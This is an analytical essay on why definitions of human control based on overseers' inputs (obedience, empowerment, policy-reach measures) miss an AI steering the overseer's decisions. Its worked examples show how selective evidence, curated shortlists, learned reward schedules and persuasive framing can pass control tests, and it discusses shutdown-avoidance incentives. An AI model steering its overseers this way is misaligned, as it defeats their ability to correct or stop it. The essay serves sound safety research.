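# Manipulation of human choices as a loophole in input-based definitions of human control

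## What it means to define human control by human inputs

Human control of an AI system is the ability of people to direct the system, correct it or switch it off. Anyone who wants to prove that a system stays under human control needs a definition exact enough for a computer to check. A natural choice is an input-based definition, under which people are in control if their inputs, such as approvals, refusals and shutdown commands, have enough effect on what happens. But an AI system can shape what people believe, see or want before they act. Because their decisions still determine the outcome, the system meets the definition even though it controlled what they decided.

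The overseer is the human whose decisions ought to control the system. Steering means bringing about an outcome by shaping the overseer's decision. The word is neutral, since a good adviser steers too. Manipulation is objectionable steering, and people disagree about what makes it objectionable.

Official descriptions of control mostly list ways people can intervene in an AI system. The International AI Safety Report of 2025, as quoted in *The Oversight Game* (2025), ties control to the ability to oversee a system and to adjust or halt it when it misbehaves. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for developers of the most advanced models, defines loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The code lists harmful manipulation as a separate risk, although it also names deception as a possible source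 of loss of control. The definition that *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) takes from the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report describes AI systems operating outside anyone's control, but doesn't explain what "control" means. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) complains that even writers who discuss the subject at length rarely establish what control is. It starts instead from people's ability to set goals and reliably achieve them, and treats ways of intervening in a system only as a means to that end.

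### World models, specifications and verifiers

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a kind of proof for which a looser definition of human control would not be precise enough. It has three components. A world model is a formal description of the system's surroundings, with variables, possible states and rules of change. A safety specification is a formal statement of what must hold in the world model for the system to count as safe. A verifier is a procedure that checks whether the system meets the specification in the world model, or bounds the probability that it does not.

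Suppose a robot arm works beside a person in a factory. The world model contains their positions and how fast each can move. The specification is that the arm never moves while the person is within half a metre of it. The verifier searches for a proof that the arm's actions will never lead to a state that breaks this rule. "The person is within half a metre" is a predicate, a condition that is either true or false of a state of the world model.

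In the formal version, a policy is a rule that gives the probabilities of the system's next action for every history of observations and actions. The world model takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what comes next, because the modeller may not know which distribution is right. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest handling human behaviour the same way, so that the model lists the ways a person might behave and the specification has to hold for each of them. The specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of policy and world model, and the verifier computes or estimates that number.

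The resulting guarantee depends on the accuracy of the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof that covers n steps supports a confidence of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ that the real system will behave as proved. For example, if ε is 0.001 and the proof covers 100 steps, the confidence is at least about 90 percent.

Dalrymple and colleagues point out that without a world model, one can verify only how a system's outputs relate to its inputs. Control concerns outcomes, so a proof of control needs the model, and the verifier can use only the model's variables, states and rules. A regulator who reads "humans remain in control" can use common sense to fill in what the phrase leaves unsaid. For a verifier, somebody has to translate the phrase into a predicate, or into a probability that the model determines, and the proof does not cover anything the translation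 omits. Button presses can certainly be variables of a world model, but whether an overseer's beliefs and values could be is a hard question.

### Causes, interventions and bits

A causal graph represents variables as points and direct influences as arrows between them. Behind the arrows stand equations, which give each variable's value from the values of its direct causes. In a simple building, fire sets off the alarm and the alarm makes people leave:

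fire → alarm → people leave

An intervention, written do(alarm = on) in standard notation, sets a variable directly and cuts it off from its usual causes. Variables downstream of the intervention change according to the equations, while those upstream stay as they were. If a student sets off the alarm, people walk out, but no fire starts. An intervention differs from an observation because someone who only hears the alarm has reason to believe there is a fire, while the student who set it off does not.

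*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) uses graphs that also contain decisions. A decision has no equation until someone picks a policy for the agent who makes it, such as "call the fire brigade if the alarm rings, otherwise do nothing". The policy completes the graph, so one can calculate what follows from any intervention.

An arrow shows that one variable affects another, and bits measure how strong the connection is. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Finding out which of four equally likely doors hides a key takes two bits. Suppose someone sets a light switch by tossing a coin. If the switch works, its position carries one bit to the lamp, because it removes all uncertainty about whether the lamp is on. A disconnected switch carries zero bits. A switch that gives the wrong result one time in ten carries about 0.53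 bits, because about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain.

### Why inputs look like the right thing to measure

Carey and Everitt give one of the plainest conditions on human inputs, and they call it obedience. Let H be the overseer's request, with H = 0 for "shut down", and let S = 0 mean that the system has shut down. A policy is obedient if

P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1.

The condition requires that the system shut down with certainty if an intervention sets the request to "shut down". Because it uses an intervention, the condition covers requests that the overseer would never in fact make, so a system that would ignore a shutdown command fails even if no command ever comes. A similar informational condition would require that the overseer's action can carry some minimum number of bits to the outcome.

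Such conditions are attractive partly because commands are easy to observe. Logs record them, and an engineer can issue one and watch what the system does. A related advantage of defining control by behaviour, according to Carey and Everitt, is that a tester need not look inside the system or assume that it is built to maximise anything.

The definition's larger attraction is that it seems to need no theory of human values. Carey and Everitt note that obedience is not "value-laden", unlike two other conditions in their account. One concerns whether the overseer asks for shutdown when it is needed, and the other whether shutdown would itself do harm. Both contain the human's true utility function, a complete numerical ranking of outcomes by how good they are for that person. Nobody has such a function. Carey and Everitt observe that if somebody did, an engineer could build a system to maximise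 it, and human instructions would lose most of their use. For much the same reason, Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, recommends openness to correction as a more "agnostic" target than the whole of human morality.

Obedience does require a definition of shutdown. For a simple program, shutdown can mean cutting the power. But cutting the power is dangerous if the system runs an electricity network, and it achieves little if the system has already passed its work to other agents. Even so, engineers have a better chance of defining shutdown for a given machine than of defining the good life.

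Dalrymple and colleagues, who want safety proofs, observe that designers often replace a vague predicate such as "harm" with a proxy that is easier to define and measure. The proxy may track the real thing well in ordinary circumstances but stop tracking it once a capable system optimises against the proxy. This is a reason for caution about defining human control by the effect of human inputs on outcomes, because that effect is also a proxy. It works well for ordinary machinery because a lathe has no influence on whether its operator wants to stop it.

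### The approve-or-stop example

The smallest example of the problem has four variables. An AI system has a plan, such as a ten-year supply contract for a hospital, and an overseer must approve or stop it.

| Variable | Meaning | Values | Depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | the overseer's values | wants the plan (1) or does not (0), equally likely | nothing else in the model |
| M | the AI's message about the plan | whatever the AI can send | the AI's policy |
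| H | the overseer's decision | approve (1) or stop (0) | L and M |
| S | the outcome | the plan goes ahead (1) or does not (0) | H alone |

The example simplifies one that Carey and Everitt use throughout their paper, in which a chatbot's training rewards it for the time people spend talking to it. Some people value the conversation and others do not. How the chatbot shapes the conversation can influence whether a user asks it to stop, and the chatbot can also disregard the request, for instance by opening a new chat window. In the approve-or-stop version, the system cannot disregard the overseer, whose decision always determines whether the plan goes ahead.

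The loophole is that M may determine H, which still determines S. A well-chosen message may get approval both from an overseer who wants the contract and from one who would have hated it. No one has tampered with the button, and a stop command would have worked, but the overseer never gives one because of the message they read.

Deleting the arrow from M to H would close the loophole, but the overseer would then decide without any information from the message. The message may be the only way for the overseer to learn that the contract has a ruinous exit clause. The definition therefore has to allow some kinds of influence from M and exclude others, and the fact that S follows H doesn't distinguish between them.

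Control can fail in this arrangement even without a manipulative message. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists what people need when safety depends on their stepping in: enough information to recognise a problem, enough time to respond and a workable way to stop the activity. A person may approve a decision without being able to evaluate it adequately. The link from H to S gives people a way to stop the activity but doesn't ensure that they have enough information or time.

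### The requirements of 2015

The worry is older than these formal definitions. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, asked how to build an AI system that cooperates when its makers try to correct it. They called such a system corrigible, and required at least four things of it:

1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
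2. It does not attempt to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures, such as shutdown buttons, when they break, or at least notifies the programmers.
4. It preserves their ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates new systems, which must be corrigible too.

Most of this list concerns whether a command reaches the machine and takes effect, which requires that the button works, keeps working, and works on the machine's successors. Conditions on human inputs capture these requirements rather well. The ban on manipulation concerns the people who give the commands. Soares and colleagues included it because an agent with almost any goal can expect to achieve more of that goal by staying switched on, and talking the programmers out of pressing the button achieves this as well as disabling the button does.

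The mathematical part of "Corrigibility" reduces the problem to a single shutdown button and gives a new list of requirements. The agent acts, the programmers either press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. If they press it, the agent should shut down. The agent should have no incentive to prevent or cause the press, should build only successors that obey shutdown commands, and should otherwise pursue its ordinary goal. This list has no separate requirement against manipulation. The ban on incentives to prevent or cause the press covers lies about whether to press the button, but no other lies.

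Soares and colleagues did put one type of manipulative action into symbols. Write a* for some default action, a⁻ for the suspect one, v for an action's value by the agent's ordinary goal when nobody presses, and p for the probability of a press. The suspect action satisfies

v(a*) > v(a⁻) and p(press; a*) > p(press; a⁻).

Under the two inequalities, the agent accepts a loss on its ordinary goal and a button press becomes less likely. These conditions are neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation. For example, an agent might take extra trouble to make a new subagent corrigible, and the programmers, seeing this, might rightly feel less need to press the button. This action satisfies both inequalities without manipulating anyone.

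*Corrigibility* (2015) did not expect much from defining deception and penalising whatever fits the definition. It argued that an agent that still gains from its programmers' false beliefs has a reason to search for exotic ways of producing them that the definition does not cover. The paper sought a system without that incentive but had no design for one. Ten years later, *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) still found little progress on defining goals that are both useful and corrigible.

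Later work often keeps the shutdown button but treats manipulation separately or not at all. Nayebi uses the five button conditions as the definition of corrigibility and makes truthfulness a separate goal for the agent. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) leaves non-deception out of its scope. It keeps a rule against trying to prevent shutdown requests but drops the rule against causing them, on the grounds that encouraging shutdown need not be undesirable when the agent's own actions would lead to catastrophe. Soares and colleagues had worried instead about an agent that gains so much from shutdown that it deliberately does harm to get its programmers to press the button. In both cases the agent influences the overseer to press the button and then shuts down as instructed.

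## Why tests on the overseer's action miss what shaped it

A short calculation using the approve-or-stop example shows how steering passes a test of control. Suppose the AI system can send one of two messages. The plain message (M = 0) describes the supply contract and leaves the overseer to decide by their own values, so H = L. The irresistible message (M = 1) gets everyone to approve, so H = 1 whatever L is. In both cases the outcome follows the decision, so S = H. Real messages do not work on everyone, but this assumption simplifies the arithmetic.

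### The causal test

The causal test is the obedience condition, P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. The intervention changes H from L to 0 under the plain message and from 1 to 0 under the irresistible message, and the plan stops in both cases. The system therefore passes both times, even though no overseer who read the irresistible message would have ordered the plan to stop.

Carey and Everitt also define a weaker version that counts only the requests people really make:

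P(S ≠ 0, H = 0) = 0.

This condition requires that the system never carry on after a request to stop. With the irresistible message, the system meets it trivially, because nobody makes such a request. A system with a disconnected stop button fails the full condition, but it would pass this one if its messages kept everyone from pressing the button.

In Carey and Everitt's chatbot example, the user is in control only if the chatbot follows instructions and also refrains from inappropriately influencing the decision to leave. Under one of their example policies, the chatbot manipulates the user and then does the opposite of what the user asks, but it has worked out the user's values and shuts down when those values call for it. This policy serves the user's values but fails the causal test, which the irresistible message passes even though it makes those values irrelevant.

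### Empowerment

A second way of testing control counts how much a person could change. It comes from research on animals and robots. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, wanted a single quantity that would explain why sugar is good for a bacterium, rank for a chimpanzee and money for a person. Their answer was that each gives its owner more influence over what happens next. They measured this influence as the greatest amount of information that an agent's actions could carry to its own later sensor readings, and called it empowerment:

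empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; S′).

Here A is the action, S′ is what the agent senses afterwards, and p(a) is the probability of each action. The mutual information I(A; S′) is the uncertainty about S′ minus the uncertainty that remains once A is known. The maximum is over all possible distributions p(a).

Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in another paper called *Empowerment*, show that if each action has exactly one result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable results. For a robot in a maze, the results are the squares it can reach in a given number of steps. An overseer who can approve or stop a plan can reach two outcomes, so their empowerment is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. A faulty stop button would lower this figure. If approval always worked but the stop command failed one time in ten, empowerment would be about 0.76 bits.

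Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, applied the measure to people and proposed that a robot should act to keep human empowerment high. In one of their simulations, a laser blocks a person's path but does not harm the robot, and the person's empowerment is greatest when the robot stands in the beam. They also define a version that runs from the person's actions to the robot's sensors. Of their measures, this is the closest to control over an AI system, because it is high when the robot responds reliably to what the person does, even if the response is not the one the person wanted. Salge and Polani offer these measures as rough guides for robots, not as a complete account of ethical behaviour.

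In the approve-or-stop example, the overseer's empowerment over the outcome is 1 bit under both the plain message and the irresistible one. The figure is the same because empowerment is a hypothetical maximum, which the overseer would reach by approving half the time and stopping half the time. An overseer who has read the irresistible message will not act this way, but that does not change the maximum. Salge and colleagues explicitly assume that whoever chooses the actions is free to act and not tied to any strategy.

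### The missing arrow

The causal test and empowerment go wrong in the same place. The example has this graph:

L → H ← M, and H → S

An intervention on H deletes both arrows into it and leaves only the last part:

H → S

In such a test, neither the message nor the overseer's values affect the decision any longer. Klyubin and colleagues show this deletion in their diagrams. The first has an arrow from the agent's sensor to its action, since animals act on what they perceive. To define empowerment, they ask the reader to imagine an agent with "free will", and they redraw the diagram without that arrow. Removing the arrow does little damage when the sensor reports sugar or the walls of a maze, but an overseer's "sensor" also receives messages from the system they are supposed to control.

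A cleverer formula of the same type would not help. These tests use only the probabilities P(S | do(H = h)), where h is "approve" or "stop". The irresistible message does not change these probabilities, so it cannot change any number calculated from them.

The two messages differ in how much the overseer's values tell us about the outcome. Under the plain message, there is one bit of uncertainty about whether the plan will go ahead, and learning L removes all of it, so the information between L and S is 1 bit. Under the irresistible message, the plan always goes ahead, so there is no uncertainty for L to remove and the information is 0 bits. The overseer's values no longer affect the outcome, but the overseer still passes the same causal test and has the same empowerment.

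### Counting the choices people actually make

An obvious repair is to drop the maximum and calculate I(H; S), the information that the overseer's decisions carry, from the actual frequencies of approving and stopping. This seems to work in the example. The plain message gives 1 bit, since half the overseers approve and half stop, and the irresistible message gives 0 bits.

A decision can also carry 0 bits when nobody has steered the overseer. If an overseer has settled views, is known to want contracts of this kind, and approves this one after reading the plain message, their decision was never in doubt, but they still got what they wanted. Any overseer who seldom needs to step in also scores low. Someone who rightly stops one plan in a hundred scores about 0.08 bits, while someone who decides by tossing a coin scores a full bit.

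A steering system could also score well. Suppose it has a second irresistible message that makes everyone stop the plan, and it tosses a coin to choose which message to send. The coin then determines every decision, but because the decisions vary and each takes effect, I(H; S) is 1 bit.

| Case | Causal test | Empowerment | Information from actual decisions | Information from values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
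| Plain message, values unknown | passes | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Irresistible message | passes | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Message chosen by coin toss | passes | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Plain message, settled overseer | passes | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0 bits |

The numbers never increase from left to right, and a theorem explains why. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, study a person who pursues a hidden goal over several steps. They prove that

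information about the goal ≤ information carried by actual behaviour ≤ empowerment.

The quantity on the left is the mutual information between the person's goal and the whole course of events. The middle one is directed information, the sum over time steps of what the actions so far reveal about the next state beyond what the earlier states revealed. The goal can affect events only through the person's actions, so events cannot carry more information about the goal than the actions put into them. The maximum is over ways of acting that include the person's actual behaviour, so that behaviour cannot carry more information than the maximum.

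Each quantity can be large while the one below it is zero. In an example from Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, a person has four possible goals and three steps in which to act. Under one robot policy, the person can flip any one of seven switches, or none, at each step, but the switches are unrelated to the goals. These eight options per step give the person 9 bits of empowerment over the three steps. Under the other policy, the person can achieve whichever goal they have, but their empowerment is only about 3.7 bits. A robot that maximised human empowerment would choose the first policy. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, likewise object that empowerment lacks a clear link to the ability to attain goals, and build a measure that starts from goals instead.

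Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also confirm that the problem with settled overseers is general. If a person pursues a known goal by a fixed rule, their actions generate no directed information, however effective they are. The researchers call maximising this information and pursuing a goal "opposite activities", because maximising it requires randomness, which someone pursuing a goal well avoids.

The settled overseer also scores zero in the last column, so replacing decisions with values does not by itself solve the problem. The 1 bit in the top row depends on the assumption that the overseer is equally likely to want the contract or not, which describes an outside observer's uncertainty. Once the observer knows the overseer's values, they learn nothing more about those values from the outcome, so the row for the settled overseer is identical to the row for the irresistible message. The two overseers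 differ in what each would have done if they had wanted something else, and none of the four columns records that.

### Measuring the reach of human policies

Turner (2021), in *Formalizing Policy-Modification Corrigibility*, starts one step further back than empowerment does. His measure concerns how far a person can change the AI's policy, and its input is the person's own policy instead of a single action:

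max over p(πᴴ) of I(πᴴ at time t; πᴬᴵ at time n).

Here πᴴ is the person's current policy and πᴬᴵ is the AI's policy at some later time, with the present situation and the AI's present policy held fixed. The maximum ranges over probability distributions on the policies that are "cognitively accessible" to the person, which roughly means those they could think of and follow. The score is high if different human policies would lead to different AI policies, and zero if the AI kills or disables the person before any correction.

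Using policies keeps the arrow from M to H in place, because an overseer's policy specifies how they respond to each message. In the example, the AI sends the irresistible message and might end up with either of two policies, "carry out the plan" or "drop the plan". If the overseer could have followed the policy "stop, whatever the message says", both results are reachable and the score is 1 bit. If the message makes it impossible to follow any such policy, the score is 0. Turner's measure can therefore give the right answer, but only after somebody has decided which policies a person could follow while reading that message, because the formula takes this as an input.

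In Turner's own example, a person and an AI decide whether to paint the walls red or blue, and the person can also reprogram the AI at a terminal. If the AI persuades, it overrides a person who merely attempts to paint the walls a certain colour but not one who is determined to. If it manipulates, the walls have some fixed chance of getting the AI's colour whatever the person does, and the AI disregards attempts to reprogram it. Manipulation lowers the score here because the example's rules make it an override. A reader objected in a comment under Turner's post that this requires defining manipulation in advance. That is easy for painted walls, but in the real world the AI could still use any kind of manipulation the definition left out. Turner replied that he was proposing a measurement he found interesting, not a solution.

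Turner also had doubts about the measurement. An AI might manipulate a person into changing its policy in many different ways without lowering its score. It might steer the person towards changes that apply only in situations that will never arise, although he thinks this problem disappears if the person has enough options. An AI that killed the person and then changed its policy as they had instructed would score well, and so might one that always adopted the opposite of the policy requested. According to another comment, the maximum may depend on policies no one would follow. For example, an AI could offer to obey anyone who first entered a torture chamber, and the offer would count in its favour. Turner concluded that the measure captures part of what people mean by corrigibility but is "definitely not safe for a smart AI to optimize against".

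### Control as an ability

There is a good case for leaving the overseer's reasons out of the definition, because control is ordinarily an ability, and people keep abilities they don't use. A driver on a straight road controls the car without turning the wheel. The settled overseer could have stopped the contract, so they deserve the full score they get under the causal test and empowerment, not the zero they get under the count of actual decisions. Salge and colleagues say that empowerment measures an agent's potential to change its future, whether or not the agent does so.

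On this view, an overseer the AI has persuaded also keeps control. When a doctor convinces a patient to have an operation, the decision is still the patient's, because the patient could refuse. Turner reasons the same way about the painted walls. Persuasion does not lower the person's score, because they presumably have accessible policies that ignore it "if they put their mind to it".

The argument depends on what "could" means. One comment on Turner's post describes a person locked in a box with a computer that gives complete power over the AI but needs a password. The person can physically type the right password, so a maximum over possible actions includes doing so, and their influence counts as enormous. But if they don't know the password, they have no such influence in practice. An overseer who has read a false account of the contract is in a similar position. They can press "stop",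 but they have no way of knowing that this is the contract to stop.

Another comment suggests grading policies by how hard they are to find and switch to, so that the score would fall as manipulation made stopping harder. This seems more accurate than a sharp line between accessible and inaccessible policies. But it requires estimating how much effort a given person would need to resist a given message, which a log of button presses doesn't record.

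If the overseer really could have stopped the plan with a moment's thought, though, the defence succeeds on its own terms, and the overseer did have control. But people want to control AI systems mainly so that they can prevent outcomes they would reject. A hospital that signs a ruinous contract benefits little from having been able to refuse if the AI made sure nobody would. It is therefore reasonable to require the ability to stop the plan, which the causal test checks well, and to require separately that the overseer's own values affect how that ability is used.

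### The red-shoes test

Turner's distinction between persuasion and manipulation addresses the second requirement. An argument about shoes is persuasion if the people who hear it buy the color they like. If everyone buys red shoes regardless of their goals, someone has manipulated them.

In the example, the test amounts to an intervention on L instead of H. One compares

P(S = 1 | do(L = 1)) and P(S = 1 | do(L = 0)),

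and leaves the AI's policy as it is. The equation for H stays in place, along with the arrow from the message. Under the plain message the two probabilities are 1 and 0, so the outcome depends on what the overseer wants. Under the irresistible message both are 1, and when the AI tosses a coin to choose its message both are one half. The settled overseer finally gets a different result from the steered one. They approved, but they would have stopped the contract if they had not wanted it.

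But overseers can all make the same choice for a good reason. If the AI truthfully warns that the contract has a ruinous exit clause, every overseer will stop the plan, whether they liked or disliked it before. Read literally, the red-shoes test would count the warning as manipulation. Turner's fuller statement avoids this by also considering how well people can achieve their goals. Manipulation, unlike persuasion, makes people less able to achieve a wide range of goals. The warning helps nearly any overseer, whereas the irresistible message harms every overseer who did not want the contract.

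It is also not enough for the choice to vary with what people want. If an AI arranged for lovers of red shoes to buy blue ones and lovers of blue shoes to buy red ones, purchases would depend perfectly on taste, but everyone would get the wrong pair. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove more generally that swapping the outcomes that go with different goals leaves the information about goals unchanged, even if nobody achieves their goal any more.

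The test also takes people's tastes as given. An AI system could first get everyone to like red shoes and then leave people alone in the shop. Each person would buy the colour they liked, and would have bought blue if they had liked blue.

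## How a system can steer decisions without touching the input channel

An AI system can steer an overseer's decisions without tampering with the stop button or sending an irresistible message. It can do this by shaping the information the overseer has, the options they choose from, or the preferences that guide their choice.

Political theorists faced a similar problem in debating how to tell who has power. One method was to see who got their way in open disagreements. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected in 1962 that this misses people who keep awkward proposals off the agenda. Steven Lukes added in *Power: A Radical View* (1974) that someone can also have power over others by shaping what they want, so there may be no disagreement to observe. The causal test has the same weakness because it determines only who would win if the overseer opposed the system.

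### Choosing what the overseer learns

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) asked whether one person can profitably influence another who reasons perfectly and knows what the first is trying to do. In their main example, a prosecutor and a judge both know that three defendants in ten are guilty. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and considers the two mistakes equally bad, so the judge convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. (At exactly 0.5 the judge has no preference, and the model assumes a conviction.) The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor must by law report the full result of the investigation, but decides what to investigate, such as which forensic tests to run and what to ask an expert witness.

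Without any investigation, the judge acquits everyone, because 0.3 is less than 0.5. A perfect investigation leads to convictions in 30 percent of cases. The prosecutor can do better than that with a less accurate test. Suppose a test comes back positive for every guilty defendant and also for a fraction q of the innocent ones. By Bayes's rule, which gives the right change in a probability after new evidence, the judge's probability of guilt after a positive result is

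P(guilty | positive) = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7q).

This is at least 0.5 as long as 0.7q is no more than 0.3, so q can be as high as 3/7. The prosecutor chooses that value, and the share of defendants convicted is

0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6.

The judge convicts six defendants in ten despite knowing that seven in ten are innocent. No other test would get the prosecutor more convictions, because a rational judge's belief in guilt must average its starting value of 0.3 across all cases. Each conviction requires a belief of at least 0.5, so the share of convictions cannot exceed 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. A judge who demanded 90 percent certainty would be harder to steer, because the limit would fall to 0.3/0.9, or one third.

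Out of 100 defendants, the judge convicts the 30 guilty ones and 30 innocent ones, and acquits the other 40. That makes 70 correct verdicts, the same number the judge would have reached by ignoring the evidence and acquitting everyone. This happens even though the prosecutor told no lies and the judge made no errors in reasoning from the evidence.

The same example works if guilt is replaced with "this contract is good for the hospital" and an AI system chooses which checks to run before the overseer decides. With the same numbers, an overseer who would otherwise have stopped every contract approves 60 percent of them. The system still passes the causal test, and the overseer still has 1 bit of empowerment. The system also passes the red-shoes test, because the outcome depends on what the overseer wants. An overseer who insisted on 90 percent certainty would stop every contract after the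 same checks.

Approve-or-stop decisions are especially open to this kind of influence. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that if the decision maker has a finite number of options, the person who designs the evidence can almost always gain, provided there is some information the designer would be glad to share. If an overseer was already going to stop the plan, slightly worse news doesn't hurt the AI, but good news may lead the overseer to approve it.

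The result depends on what economists call commitment, which means that the prosecutor chooses an investigation in advance, the judge sees which one, and the prosecutor cannot distort or hide the findings. Some institutions impose roughly these conditions. Major medical journals, for example, accept a randomised trial only if the researchers registered it before enrolling anyone. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the outcome stays the same if the prosecutor may withhold findings but can send only messages that the judge can verify. They also show that a prosecutor with less power to commit never does better against a rational judge, so 60 percent is the maximum.

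An overseer may be worse off than the judge, because they may not know which checks the AI system considered and left out. If the overseer believes a check is perfectly accurate when every contract passes it, they will approve every contract, and the ceiling no longer holds. Knowing how the system chose its evidence therefore gives the overseer some protection, although the judge had that knowledge and still made 30 wrongful convictions.

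A competing source of evidence can help more. Suppose a defence lawyer may order a further test after seeing the prosecutor's result. A positive result has left the judge's probability of guilt at exactly 0.5, and the judge acquits if it falls any lower. The defence orders a test that proves guilt for 2 percent of guilty defendants and shows nothing for anyone else. When it shows nothing, the probability of guilt falls to about 0.495 and the judge acquits. Convictions drop from 60 percent of defendants to 0.6 percent. The prosecutor's best response is a perfectly accurate investigation, because no further test can then change the judge's belief. The judge convicts the 30 percent of defendants who are guilty and nobody else.

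This result depends on the two lawyers wanting opposite things. If an overseer asks a second AI system to check the first and both benefit from approval, neither has a reason to correct the other's selection of evidence. Adding informants can even do harm. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* studies such games and finds that in some settings competition makes informants reveal less, which can leave the decision-maker worse off.

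### Steering people who learn from experience

People do not apply Bayes's rule perfectly, and a machine can learn how they depart from it. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, built programs that did this. In one experiment, people repeatedly chose between two squares on a screen, and after each choice a smiling or sad face showed whether they had earned a reward. Before each choice, a program called the adversary, designed to make people prefer one square (the target), decided which squares would give a reward. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the whole task, and people received whatever it had assigned to the square they chose.

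The adversary learned by trial and error, which would have taken far too long with human players. Dezfouli and colleagues therefore fitted a neural network to the choices of 484 earlier players and trained the adversary against that network. They then tested the adversary on 157 new people, who chose the target square 70 percent of the time. Both squares had the same number of rewards, so one might have expected 50 percent.

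In simulations, the adversary placed rewards on the target when the player was likely to choose it, and on the other square when the player was unlikely to choose that one. The rewards on the other square counted towards the required 25, but players rarely collected them. The method needed a good model of the player. When Dezfouli and colleagues tested an adversary trained against a standard learning algorithm on their model of human players, the target's share of choices fell to about 58 percent.

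In one of their other experiments, a test of attention, people had to press a key for common shapes and hold back for rare ones. An adversary that changed only the order of the shapes modestly raised the average number of errors, from 9.5 to 11.7 in 350 trials. In another, a ten-round investment game, people decided how much money to entrust to the adversary, which then decided how much to return. An adversary trained to maximise its own earnings made generous repayments at first and cut them once people trusted it. Another, trained by the same method to equalise earnings, narrowed the gap between the players.

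Other researchers had already used the task with the two squares. Dan and Loewenstein (2019), in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, launched a competition to test whether mathematical models of choice influence people more effectively than psychological rules of thumb. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (2025) reports that the organisers tested the entries on 3,521 people, who each made 100 choices. Each option again had 25 rewards. One algorithm gave rewards on the favoured side in a regular pattern with slowly lengthening gaps, and suspended the pattern when the player chose the other side.

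*Attractor Inversion* (2026) reanalysed adversarial rewards of this kind using networks small enough to interpret. It found that the adversaries shift the preference that a player's choices return to when no reward comes, rather than steering each choice separately. An auditor who examined single decisions would therefore miss the influence, and the paper proposes a way to detect it from the dynamics as a whole.

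The participants had no reason to care which square they picked, which probably made them easy to steer. A hospital manager who can recognize a bad contract will resist more. But the experiment shows that a system can shift choices substantially while every reward it delivers is genuine and every choice takes effect.

### Choosing what the overseer can pick

Suppose six suppliers bid for the hospital's contract, and an AI system has to cut the list to three. The overseer then chooses freely, with accurate information about every supplier on the shortlist. The table shows how each supplier scores by the overseer's values and by the AI system's goal.

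| Supplier | Overseer's score | AI system's score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 10 |
| B | 80 | 30 |
| C | 70 | 20 |
| D | 60 | 100 |
| E | 50 | 40 |
| F | 40 | 0 |

If the system shortlists suppliers A, B and C, the overseer picks A. If it shortlists D, E and F, the overseer picks D, the system's first choice but only the overseer's fourth. Nobody pressures the overseer, who picks D because it is the best supplier on that list.

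To get a supplier chosen from a shortlist of three, the system must list it with two suppliers the overseer likes less. It can therefore secure any of the overseer's top four suppliers, but never E or F. With a list of two, it could also secure E. In general, a system that picks k options out of n can secure any of the overseer's top n − k + 1, so a longer shortlist leaves it fewer outcomes to choose from. The right to reject the whole list also limits the system. An overseer who would accept nothing below 65 would reject a list on which D was the best option. But to set that standard sensibly, they would have to know that better suppliers had bid.

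The tests of control do not detect this. Whichever of the three suppliers the overseer names gets the contract, so the system passes the causal test. Empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, for both shortlists. It would be about 2.58 bits for the full list of six, so empowerment reflects the shorter list but not the removal of the overseer's three favourites. An overseer with different tastes might have picked E or F, so the red-shoes test also gives a good result.

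The nearest experimental evidence comes from shopping. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular readers of e-books to choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. One group used a search page that put sponsored books at the top. A second group talked to a chatbot that showed sponsored books first but described all of them neutrally. A third group talked to a chatbot instructed to steer them towards the sponsored books.

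Position alone had very little effect on how often people picked a sponsored book. They would pick one about 20 percent of the time by chance. The figure was 22.4 percent with the search page, too close to chance to count as an effect, and 26.8 percent with the neutral chatbot. The persuading chatbot raised it to 61.2 percent. The small effect of position suggests that an AI system gains little from merely reordering a list. The experiment did not test leaving options out, which is a stronger way to steer choices, because participants could keep looking through the catalogue.

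The persuading chatbots did something close to leaving options out, though. They often added warnings to their descriptions of the other books, or described them briefly and flatly, and hardly anyone will pick a book that sounds dull, even if it is still available. Of all the techniques Salvi and colleagues counted, these two had the strongest association with the choice of a sponsored book, stronger than any form of praise. Because the chatbots chose when to use each technique, this comparison doesn't prove that the disparagement caused the choices. But it is consistent with the shortlist, where an option wins because its rivals are worse.

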